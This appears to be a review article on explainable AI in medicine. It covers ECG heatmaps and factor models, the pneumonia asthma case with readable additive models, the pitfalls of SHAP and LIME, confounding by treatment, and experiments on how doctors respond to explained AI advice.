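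The researchers also replaced the most highlighted 30% of each beat with noisy straight lines and measured the networks' accuracy, which had been above 0.95 for every diagnosis. Replacing the regions that Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, highlighted left accuracy at 0.92, so the networks barely needed them. Replacing those that SmoothGrad highlighted reduced accuracy to about 0.50, the level of guessing. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the trace, was also the most stable method, with a correlation of 0.82 between networks.

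However, SmoothGrad failed another test, in which Arends and colleagues replaced the learned weights of an atrial fibrillation network with random ones. The new heatmaps still partly resembled the originals, so some of what SmoothGrad highlights comes from the shape of the heartbeat or the design of the network rather than from what the network learned. This may also partly explain SmoothGrad's stability.

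### When the trace looks normal

A highlight is most useful when cardiologists have a criterion for judging the part of the signal it marks. First-degree heart block, for example, means a PR interval longer than 200 milliseconds. If a network reports this condition and highlights the PR interval, a cardiologist can check the diagnosis by measuring the interval, regardless of how the network reached its conclusion.

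Networks can also infer things that cardiologists don't normally read from an ECG, such as a person's age, their risk of death, or a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes interpretability as particularly important for such predictions. Highlights are least informative for these same predictions, however. As Arends and colleagues point out, a highlight on the T wave could refer to its height, its shape or the time the heart takes to recover. If the trace looks normal, the cardiologist has no basis for choosing between them.

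Researchers can't easily test such highlights against expert markings either, because experts don't know which part of a normal-looking trace to mark. An ultrasound scan can confirm the prediction that the heart is pumping weakly, but not the explanation for that prediction.

*Explainable age prediction using a transformer trained on diverse global electrocardiograms* reports that the network's highlights were, on average, strongest on the P wave and the flat stretch after it, at about 0.13, and weakest on the T wave, at 0.06. This suggests that the network estimates age largely from the activity of the upper chambers and the signal's passage to the lower ones. But the averages don't show whether an older person's P wave is longer, flatter or earlier.

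Arends and colleagues propose a scale of explanations that puts heatmaps at level 1, just above no explanation. A level 2 explanation shows how changing the ECG would change the prediction, and a level 3 explanation identifies the feature that matters, such as a raised ST segment. Developers can aim for these levels by putting a readable stage between the trace and the prediction, as the retinal system does with its tissue map.

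### Measuring the waves first

One readable stage is a list of the height, length and area of each wave, which hospital ECG machines already measure. A second model can make its prediction from those numbers, and a clinician who doubts a measurement can check it on the trace.

Zhou, Luo and Du (2026), in *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, used this approach to detect left ventricular hypertrophy, which is excess muscle in the heart's main pumping chamber. They took 2,258 ECGs with this diagnosis and 9,434 normal ones from PTB-XL+, a public collection that includes measurements from three analysis programs. Each ECG had 529 to 782 measurements, depending on the program.

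The best model, which combines 300 small decision trees, had an accuracy score of 0.983 to 0.986, where 0.5 is chance. With one commercial program's measurements, it correctly identified 87.8% of the abnormal ECGs and 98.3% of the normal ones. Logistic regression scored 0.974 and 0.975 with the two larger sets of measurements and 0.952 with the smallest. It is more transparent than the tree model, although a regression with hundreds of inputs is still hard to interpret. Using it for the second stage lowered the score by about 0.01 to 0.03.

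The study doesn't establish how much performance is lost compared with a deep network, because Zhou and colleagues did not train one on the same ECGs. They cite scores of 0.919 to 0.936 for deep networks that detected hypertrophy in earlier work, but those networks also had to handle other heart conditions, which is harder than telling enlarged ventricles from normal ECGs.

The labels make the task even easier, because cardiologists assigned them by reading the ECGs. The model had to reproduce those readings, not determine how much muscle the heart had. Traditional ECG criteria typically detect only 20–50% of enlarged ventricles, so some of the patients labelled normal may have had the condition. Testing against ultrasound scans would give a much better idea of how much accuracy is lost by using measurements.

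The tree model is not transparent, so Zhou and colleagues used SHAP to rank its inputs. The most important measurement was the length of the T wave in one chest lead with the first program, its height in the same lead with the second, and its height in a limb lead with the third. All three reflect the heart's recovery after each beat, which an enlarged ventricle is known to disturb. But the main reason a clinician would see for a score depends on which program the hospital bought. Age was among the top five inputs with all three programs, so part of a patient's score may come from their age rather than the trace.

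Named measurements are at least easy to compare with medical knowledge. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) cites a study in which SHAP and LIME explanations closely matched the features cardiologists use to diagnose disorders of the heart's electrical conduction.

Some traces are hard to measure, however. The age-prediction study excluded 17.6% of its ECGs from the analysis of highlights because software could not locate the waves or produced implausible values. The excluded ECGs were more likely to have abnormal rhythms, so a system built on measurements might fail more often for patients with heart disease. It would also miss anything the software does not measure, such as small notches in the QRS complex.

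### Redrawing the trace from a few factors

A network can instead learn its own short description of a heartbeat. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder compresses the beat into a few numbers, called factors, and a decoder redraws the beat from them. To find out what a factor means, a researcher changes only that factor and looks at the redrawn beat. If the P wave moves away from the QRS complex, the factor controls the PR interval.

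In 2022, a Utrecht team that included some of Arends's co-authors published a system of this kind, called FactorECG. It was trained on typical beats from 1.1 million ECGs and needed only 21 factors. One factor followed heart rate closely, with a correlation of 0.96. Others were harder to name, and even the factor most closely related to the length of the QRS complex had an absolute correlation with it of only 0.47.

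The team then made predictions from the factors and compared them with those of an ordinary deep network. FactorECG is easier to interpret and scored almost as well, with 0.94 against the network's 0.96 for standard diagnoses, 0.90 against 0.91 for a low ejection fraction, and 0.76 against 0.75 for death within a year.

In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) found a much larger loss of accuracy. They trained an autoencoder with 80 factors on more than three million ECGs and measured how much accuracy fell with each step towards readability. For age, the table shows the average error in years, so lower values are better. For sex and death within five years, higher values are better.

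| What the model uses | Age error (years) | Sex | Death within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network, full ten seconds | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Deep network, one typical beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Deep network, redrawn beat | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small network, 80 factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model, 80 factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN, 80 factors | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

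Accuracy in predicting death fell from 0.87 with the full recording to 0.76 with a readable linear model. Some of the loss came from using a single beat, which removes information about rhythm. More came from redrawing the beat, which smooths away fine details, and the most came from replacing the small network with a linear model.

The Utrecht comparison avoided two of these losses. Its ordinary deep network also saw only one typical beat, so the comparison could not show how much accuracy is lost by discarding the rhythm. To predict ejection fraction and death from the factors, the team used a model built from many decision trees, which kept accuracy high but needed SHAP to explain it. They used logistic regression only for the standard diagnoses, where it reduced performance by 0.02. A fully readable model may therefore lose little accuracy on conditions that cardiologists already recognise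 but much more on predictions about the future, though the two studies used different patients and tasks.

Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth recovering. Patlatzoglou and colleagues found that a network trained on original beats did about 9% worse on beats redrawn by the autoencoder, so it must have relied on details that the redrawing removed. These could be subtle signs of disease, but they could also be traces of muscle activity or a pacemaker, which might predict death in one hospital's records but not in another's.

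SCAN, the least accurate model in the table, can also run in reverse, generating the typical heartbeat for a given age. Those for older people have longer PR intervals, lower QRS complexes and a longer recovery time. The age network's heatmap lacks this kind of detail, although SCAN's output describes a population and a different model, not one patient's prediction.

FactorECG's drawings also exposed a possible fault in the model for low ejection fraction. One of the model's important factors raised the ST segment, which suggests that the model was partly detecting heart attacks in progress. These are common among patients in a large hospital but not among apparently healthy people who come for screening, so the model might do worse in screening. A heatmap over the same part of the beat would not have shown whether the segment was raised, lowered or sloping.

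A clinician can check the first stage by laying the redrawn beat over the patient's own. For FactorECG, the average correlation between the two was 0.90, but it fell to 0.62–0.70 for suspected heart attacks with a raised ST segment and for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm. The factors describe some of the most urgent ECGs least accurately, but a clinician who saw a poor match would know not to rely on the factors.

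## Pneumonia and falls: contribution, cause and readable models

The columns of a clinical table have names and meanings, so a developer can often make the whole model readable, rather than only the first stage as with the ECG factors. The best-known argument for doing this comes from a mid-1990s pneumonia project, whose most accurate models had probably learned a dangerous pattern.

The project aimed to predict each pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A less accurate method, which produces readable if-then rules, produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma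 were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

The pattern was real because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent home patients whose low risk depended on being in hospital.

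The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as removing the asthma column, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

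### A model made of 56 graphs

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables. About 11% of the patients had died. The researchers trained an additive model of this form:

log-odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *g*₁(age, cancer) + …

Each *f* is a curve learned from the data and can bend or jump where an ordinary regression would have a straight line. Each *g* covers a pair of variables and appears as a heat map. The software fits the single-variable curves first, then searches for pairs that explain the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the full model has 56 graphs. To calculate a patient's risk, a person reads one number off each graph and adds these numbers to the baseline. Each extra point in the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

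The asthma graph immediately showed the old pattern of lower predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk by Caruana, the team believes the 1990s neural network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease without anyone realising.

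The graphs also showed that predicted risk did not vary between heart rates of 40 and 120, because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The dataset apparently stored every normal heart rate as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

A developer can repair the model by setting the asthma graph to zero or by redrawing it. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so zeroing one does not change the average prediction. A doctor has to judge how high a redrawn graph should be, because the data contain too few patients with asthma who went without intensive care to determine it. Deleting the asthma column and retraining is riskier than zeroing the graph. Caruana and colleagues warn that the other graphs change when a variable is added or removed, so the graphs for wheezing or chronic lung disease could absorb part of the asthma effect.

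Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original model correct for health insurers, who don't need the repair because they want to predict deaths under the care patients normally get. The model becomes dangerous only when its predictions change that care.

Reading every graph also becomes impractical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict hospital readmission from 3,956 variables, and the resulting model had 4,456 terms. They presented it by listing the six largest contributions for each of three patients. Those contributions are exact, unlike LIME's, but a short list can omit the same things that LIME's explanations can. A harmful pattern that affects few patients could be in one of the thousands of graphs that nobody would check.

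### Would LIME have found the asthma pattern?

LIME did not exist in the 1990s, but we can work out roughly what it would have shown. Suppose a network predicts a risk of 6% for patients with asthma and 11% for otherwise identical patients without it. For a patient with asthma, LIME would give "asthma = yes" a coefficient of about −0.05, and a doctor who saw that bar would probably find it strange. But most patients don't have asthma, and their LIME charts would show the same pattern as "asthma = no" with a coefficient of +0.05, which is much easier to overlook.

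Either bar might also be missing, since LIME shows at most ten inputs by default and the pneumonia table has 46. Coefficients for rare conditions vary more between runs because LIME draws yes-or-no values at their frequency in the training data. If 5% of patients had asthma, only about 250 of 5,000 artificial patients would have it, and the asthma coefficient would vary more than twice as much as the coefficient of a variable split evenly between yes and no.

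So LIME could have exposed the pattern if the developers had explained the predictions for many patients with asthma and paid attention to the bar for asthma. A developer today could also calculate SHAP values for every patient and plot those for asthma. Finding the pattern in the additive model depends less on luck, because a reviewer who goes through its 56 graphs sees every variable. The additive model is also easier to fix, because a developer can redraw its asthma graph, and a neural network has no such graph.

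A clinician who saw "asthma: lowers risk" for one patient could conclude that the network's score was lower because the record mentioned asthma. The idea that asthma lowers risk conflicts with medical knowledge, which is a good reason to distrust the score. The bar doesn't show whether patients with asthma died less often in the training data, or why, and it doesn't mean that this patient can safely go home.

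### From contribution to cause

Readers can easily mistake a claim about the model for a claim about the disease. The table separates three claims they might make about asthma after seeing the chart.

| Claim | In the pneumonia case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model used asthma | True | The model's own graph, or a faithful explanation |
| Asthma predicts survival | True for patients who get the usual care | Outcomes of new patients treated in the same way |
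| Having asthma makes pneumonia less deadly | False | An experiment, or an analysis that accounts for differences in treatment |

A model can also use an input that has no predictive value if it has fitted a chance pattern in a small dataset, and it can leave a highly predictive input unused because another column carries the same information.

Doctors can't change whether a patient has asthma, but they can change treatments, which many clinical models use as inputs. Vasopressors, for example, raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, and doctors give higher doses to patients in deeper shock. The table shows deaths among 200 invented patients.

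| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate shock | 16 of 80 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Severe shock | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All patients | 28 of 100 (28%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |

Assume that the patients in each row are otherwise alike, so that the higher dose prevents deaths. A network that receives the dose but not the severity of shock will still accurately predict a risk of 43% for patients on the high dose and 28% for those on the low dose. With these 200 patients as the background, SHAP correctly attributes +7.5 percentage points to the high dose. A doctor who responded by cutting the dose would lower the predicted risk by 15 points but raise the patient's actual risk by 5 or 10 points.

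Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment also affects the outcome. If the network also received the severity of shock, the contribution of the high dose would become negative, which is correct in this example. But real records leave out much of what doctors see at the bedside, and an attribution can't show whether the recorded variables are enough to remove the confounding.

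*From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* makes the same point about pregnancy complications and recommends causal methods for choosing treatments. One of these is target-trial emulation, in which researchers analyse existing records as if they came from a planned experiment. *To explain or not to explain* warns that clinicians may assume causality when they see an explanation.

Readable models have this limitation too. In the readmission study by Caruana and colleagues, the six largest contributions for one patient all came from drugs, including several used in chemotherapy. The researchers interpreted the high doses as a sign that the patient's cancer was responding poorly. Nobody would expect withholding the drugs to keep this patient out of hospital, but the graphs alone do not rule that out.

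### Explanations in sepsis research

Studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, produce many explanations of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 75 studies of models that predict death or other outcomes in adults with sepsis. Of these, 64 included explanations, most often from SHAP. The explanations commonly highlighted age, lactate and vasopressor use, among other inputs. Mazza and colleagues caution that vasopressor dose, lactate and mechanical ventilation may reflect how ill a patient is, how the patient is responding to treatment or why doctors chose that treatment.

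Most of the explanations ranked inputs across all patients rather than for individual patients. Few studies connected an explanation to a treatment decision, a risk threshold or anything a clinician did. The models had also received little testing. Only 3 of the 75 studies included a prospective evaluation, and 27 used external data. Mazza and colleagues judged 45 studies to be at high risk of bias and none to be clearly at low risk.

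Of the 75 studies, 69 used versions of the MIMIC database, which comes from a single Boston hospital, so similar rankings in many of them would not independently confirm each other. If doctors there start vasopressors in a particular way, that habit can shape the explanations in dozens of papers.

### Using SHAP to design a model of falls

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, point out that different users may need very different information about a model. A developer who uses an explanation to improve a model has a big advantage over a clinician, because the developer can test whether the improvement worked.

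Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models*, used SHAP in this way. They had the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in the Lothian region of Scotland, 8,489 of whom had a fall or related injury within a year. The model they wanted to improve was a Cox model, a long-established type of regression for the time until an event:

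rate of falls = baseline rate × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

If a Cox model's coefficient for a past stroke were 0.4, a stroke would multiply the predicted rate of falls by about 1.5, whatever the patient's other values. This makes the model readable, but somebody has to decide which variables to include, which need a nonlinear term, and which pairs interact, and a hundred variables form 4,950 possible pairs.

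To help with these decisions, the team trained a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees, and applied SHAP to it. Their preprint, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, describes how they turned the attributions into recommendations:

- They recommended dropping a variable if its average attribution was negligible.
- They recommended a curve if a variable's attributions had almost no correlation with its values. This would happen if both very low and very high body weight raised the risk, an effect that a straight line would miss.
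- To find interactions, they split the patients by one variable, such as age, and checked whether the attributions of other variables differed between the groups. Atrial fibrillation, for example, generally lowered the forest's predicted risk in people under 65 and raised it in older people.

The rule for curves can miss a nonlinear effect. If the risk stayed flat until age 70 and then climbed steeply, the attributions would still correlate strongly with age, so the rule would not recommend a curve.

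The table compares the final models with plain Cox models that kept every variable. The C-index is the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients falls first. A calibration slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, usually because the model has fitted chance patterns.

| | 59 variables: plain | 59 variables: SHAP-guided | 409 variables: plain | 409 variables: SHAP-guided |
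|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| Parameters | 73 | 70 | 423 | 129 |
| Calibration slope | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.846 | 0.952 |

SHAP made little difference with the 59 variables the team had chosen in advance. The gain of 0.004 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.001 to 0.007, so it is probably real but too small to matter for most patients. SHAP helped more when the developers started with all 409 variables. They used it to drop 304, and the resulting model predicted better with less than a third of the parameters. These figures don't show whether SHAP did better than penalised regression, an older technique that can also discard weak variables.

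SHAP's weaknesses do less harm in variable selection than at the bedside. If SHAP values lead the developers to drop an important variable, the Cox model will probably do worse on the test patients, and the developers can put the variable back. Clinicians never see the SHAP values, because the Cox formula itself shows how each variable affects the predicted risk.

The developers still have to be strict about which interactions they accept, because in a field as large as falls research it is evidently not hard to find support for a pattern after the fact. The version that Yan and colleagues submitted in June 2026 recommended 221 interactions, and its abstract said existing literature supported all of them. It also reported a larger gain in the C-index, from 0.805 to 0.815, on a somewhat different group of patients. The version published in November has only four interactions when using 59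 variables and two when using 409.

The final coefficients also don't show what causes falls. The 59-variable model includes an interaction between age and loop diuretics, which doctors often prescribe for heart failure. Heart failure can also make people unsteady, so the coefficient doesn't show that stopping the drug would prevent falls. It would also be a mistake to assume that a variable doesn't contribute to falls because the analysis favors leaving it out. In the preprint, the SHAP results favored dropping visual impairment, probably because few records mentioned it, but poor eyesight can still make a person trip.

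### The case for transparent models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) quotes the core of her argument. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin concludes that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere.

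A surrogate can still be right for the patient in question, as the introduction showed with the one-unit network. Rudin's argument is stronger as a practical warning, because someone who reads a surrogate for a real network rarely knows where the surrogate is wrong.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on explanations from colleagues who may not know exactly how they reached a judgement. An explanation may also help a user predict how the output would change with different inputs. The comparison with science is limited, because a clinician who reads a LIME list usually doesn't know what the approximation leaves out, whereas a physicist who ignores friction does.

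*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) argues instead that clinicians don't need explanations, and that trust should come from rigorous validation and from studies of how a model affects medical decisions. Validation alone would not have caught the asthma problem. The test patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care, so the network's predictions of low risk for them would have looked correct. A study of hospitals that used the network for admissions could have revealed the harm, but only after some of them had sent patients with asthma home. Reading the graphs first is safer and takes less work than running such a study.

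The strength of Rudin's case also depends on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Rudin thinks the loss is often negligible for tables of meaningful variables. The table below combines results from Caruana and colleagues with those from *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 study predicted deaths and long stays in intensive care from 36 variables. The eICU database covers about 200 US hospitals. Boosting adds up many small models, usually decision trees, and the result is not readable.

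| Task | Logistic regression | Additive model with pairs | Boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.849 | – |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 | – |
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 0.862 | – | 0.877 | 0.829 |
| Long stay, MIMIC-IV | 0.780 | – | 0.806 | 0.765 |
| Death, eICU | 0.819 | – | 0.841 | 0.789 |
| Long stay, eICU | 0.762 | – | 0.759 | 0.549 |
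| Death, trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on eICU | 0.810 | – | 0.809 | 0.774 |
| Death, trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-IV | 0.845 | – | 0.844 | 0.814 |

The additive model lost essentially no predictive performance. The 1990s neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. Much of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from learning the shape of each curve. The regression used ranges that doctors had defined, such as ages 64 to 68, and when Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its score fell by about 0.01.

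Yu and colleagues found that boosting beat logistic regression by 0.015 to 0.026 on three of the four tasks within a single database. The lead disappeared when the models were applied to the other database, so part of it may have come from patterns specific to one database. The neural networks did worst throughout, but this is weak evidence against deep learning, because Yu and colleagues partly attribute the very low score of 0.549 to training the network without first putting the variables on a common scale.

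The sepsis review seems to show the opposite. In 17 comparisons from nine studies, machine learning models outperformed traditional severity scores by a median of 0.108. But doctors use those scores for many kinds of patient, and most of the scores are much older than the data. To measure how much performance is lost by using a readable model, researchers would have to train one on the same patients and variables as the complex model.

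Rudin's case is weaker for data that do not start out as a table, because simple models lost more accuracy on the ECGs and hospital record sequences described earlier.

### Contributions need a sensible reference value

A readable model can still come with a misleading explanation. Yu and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to predict death in hospital and wrote software to list each variable's contribution. Because the software multiplied each coefficient by the patient's value, it listed sodium as raising the risk in almost every case, whatever the patient's sodium level.

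Suppose the coefficients are 0.01 per mmol/l of sodium and 0.3 per mg/dl of creatinine. One patient has a normal sodium of 140 and a raised creatinine of 2.1. The table shows how much sodium and creatinine each contribute to the log-odds of death under three reference values.

| Reference values | Sodium of 140 | Creatinine of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Healthy person: 140 and 1.0 | 0 | +0.33 |
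| Average intensive care patient: 138 and 1.5 | +0.02 | +0.18 |

Multiplying a coefficient by the raw sodium value compares the patient with someone who has no sodium in their blood. Everyone alive has far more than that, so a positive coefficient always produces a large positive contribution, and here a normal result looks like the main reason for concern. Checking the total would not reveal the error, because the contributions and the regression's constant still add up to the right score.

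The software also printed Fahrenheit temperatures with a Celsius label and described normal or low temperatures as fever. Three physicians rated 50 of these explanations for clinical usefulness, giving them an average of 2.07 out of 5. These defects did not affect the regression's predictions, and anyone who looked at its coefficients could have found the problem with sodium.

Caruana and colleagues avoid the problem by centring each graph on the average training patient. This reference has a drawback in intensive care, where the average patient is very ill. With the coefficients above, a creatinine of 1.4 contributes −0.03 compared with the average intensive care patient and +0.12 compared with a healthy person. Both numbers are correct, but a doctor who saw only the −0.03 might think the raised creatinine was reassuring.

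## What clinicians do when shown an explanation

A doctor who sees −0.03 beside a raised creatinine in an explanation chart might feel reassured, check the result or ignore the chart. Researchers can only find out which by watching doctors make decisions, and few have done so. In the sepsis review described earlier, few of the 75 studies connected an explanation to anything a clinician did.

Some experiments measure whether doctors accept a system's advice, and others measure whether their decisions are correct. Suppose a doctor plans to order two units of blood, the system recommends four, and the doctor changes the order to four. The advice helped if the patient needed four units and did harm if the patient needed two, but a study that measured only acceptance would count both cases the same way. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to know the right answers,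 include some wrong advice, and compare explained advice with the same advice unexplained. None of the experiments below on non-imaging data met all three requirements.

### Advice on ordering blood

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They read short patient descriptions in sets of six, made a decision, saw the system's advice and decided again. Every doctor used three versions of the system. One gave only the result, another added a SHAP chart, and the third added both a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation.

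The researchers measured acceptance as the weight of advice:

(final order − first order) / (advice − first order)

A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. If the system recommends four units and the doctor moves from two to three, the score is 0.5. The table shows the averages. Higher scores are better on the three questionnaires, and the usability scale runs from 0 to 100.

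| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Usability | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Trust | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |

Acceptance rose more among doctors in emergency departments than in surgical departments. Emergency doctors' scores rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with SHAP, and to 0.83 when the clinical interpretation was added to SHAP. In surgical departments the corresponding scores were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, and these differences could be due to chance.

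These results don't show whether the doctors ordered the right amount of blood. The study's abstract doesn't report any wrong advice, and the scores don't separate good advice from bad. Higher acceptance was an improvement if all the advice was right, but if some of it was wrong, the most persuasive version probably did the most harm in those cases.

The questionnaire answers may partly reflect a general good impression of the system. One usability item was whether the system had too much inconsistency. Average agreement on a five-point scale fell from 2.49 with the result alone to 1.84 with both additions, although an explanation doesn't make the advice itself more consistent.

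The clinical interpretation added both medical content and a different format, so it is also unclear which of these the doctors liked. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another attribution method among medical students and members of the public. Participants trusted the other method more and found it easier to understand, seemingly mostly because they preferred text to charts. A clinical interpretation can also include medical knowledge that the model never used, like the reasons GPT-4 wrote in the survey about intensive care notes.

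### Doses for patients with sepsis

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice itself. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctors saw either the clinical information alone or the clinical information with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by an AI system, or the AI system's dose with a list of the most important inputs.

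The AI system's advice changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour, compared with the doses doctors chose for the same patients without advice. When the advice came with a list of inputs as an explanation, the change was 85 ml per hour. The average change in vasopressor dose was the same with and without the list. The advice clearly influenced the doctors, but the explanation did not measurably add to its influence.

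Doctors do not agree on the best doses for sepsis, so the researchers could not score the prescriptions as right or wrong. A change of 90 ml per hour might have helped some patients and harmed others.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may already have persuaded every doctor who could be persuaded, or that the list was too basic. Several doctors also said that the inputs on the list did not seem physiologically plausible. If a system finds patterns doctors don't know about, a faithful explanation of it may look wrong to them.

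The doctors rated the lists between 2.0 and 2.2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. In the transfusion study, however, trust, satisfaction and usability all correlated with acceptance. The studies involved different decisions and charts and measured influence differently, so it is hard to say why their results conflict. But questionnaires are evidently not a safe substitute for observing what doctors prescribe.

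Explanations don't always improve clinicians' questionnaire responses. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), adding explanations to a risk score did not significantly change healthcare professionals' satisfaction, trust or sense that they understood the recommendation.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic experiment by the same group. Thirty-eight doctors each examined six patients with sepsis in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, they chose doses, saw a recommendation on a large screen and chose again. The researchers had invented the six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme over- or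 underdoses.

The screen also showed four explanations. They covered how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how changing the dose would affect the predicted risk of death, which five inputs mattered most, and which three past cases had influenced the system most.

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion. The 29% excludes those cases, so 83% is the fairer comparison.

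Stopping 29% of safe advice would matter more in a real hospital, where unsafe advice should be much rarer than one in three. If one recommendation in 20 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 32 of every 100 recommendations, and only four of those would be unsafe.

Eye-tracking glasses also provided usable data for half of the doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* that these doctors' eyes settled on the screen an average of 704 times when the advice was safe and 962 times when it was unsafe. The average for each explanation rose from 75 to 94, but with 19 doctors this could have been chance. Festor and colleagues add that the doctors did not look at the monitor or chart more after unsafe advice. The doctors seem to have recognised a dangerous dose from the dose itself.

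Telling the safe cases from the unsafe ones was probably easy. When the researchers tested the cases on other doctors beforehand, they agreed with 93% of the labels. A moderately wrong dose would be harder to spot, and an explanation might then be more useful.

The experiment could not show whether explanations help doctors catch errors. Every recommendation came with explanations, so there was nothing to compare them with. Each patient's explanations were also the same whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so they contained no clue to the error. Nagendran and colleagues recognise both problems and suggest a larger experiment with good explanations, poor ones or none. Their 2023 paper cites a more direct test, in which explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor advice about psychiatric drugs.

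### Predictions about lung cancer treatment

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' predictions with real patients' outcomes. The 100 patients selected had advanced lung cancer and had received immunotherapy. Ten lung cancer experts and ten other doctors each judged ten patients, so each patient was judged by one doctor from each group. The doctors predicted whether treatment would control the cancer, meaning shrink it or at least stop its growth for a time. They then saw a model's prediction and SHAP charts, and predicted again.

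Prelaj and colleagues present the rise in accuracy from 57% to 65% as evidence that the tool is clinically useful. But treatment controlled the cancer in 65 of the 100 patients, so a doctor who predicted success for everyone would also have been right 65% of the time. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with model and SHAP | Predicting success for everyone |
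|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for all patients | 57% | 65% | 65% |
| Correct when treatment controlled the cancer | 72% | 87% | 100% |
| Correct when it did not | about 29% | about 24% | 0% |

Most of the improvement seems to have come from doctors predicting treatment success more often. That could still be somewhat useful, since Prelaj and colleagues want doctors to miss fewer patients who would benefit. But the doctors became slightly worse at recognising patients whose treatment would fail.

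The doctors also predicted how long each patient would live, choosing from five ranges. They were right 16.5% of the time without the tool and 22.5% of the time with it. Choosing at random would be right 20% of the time.

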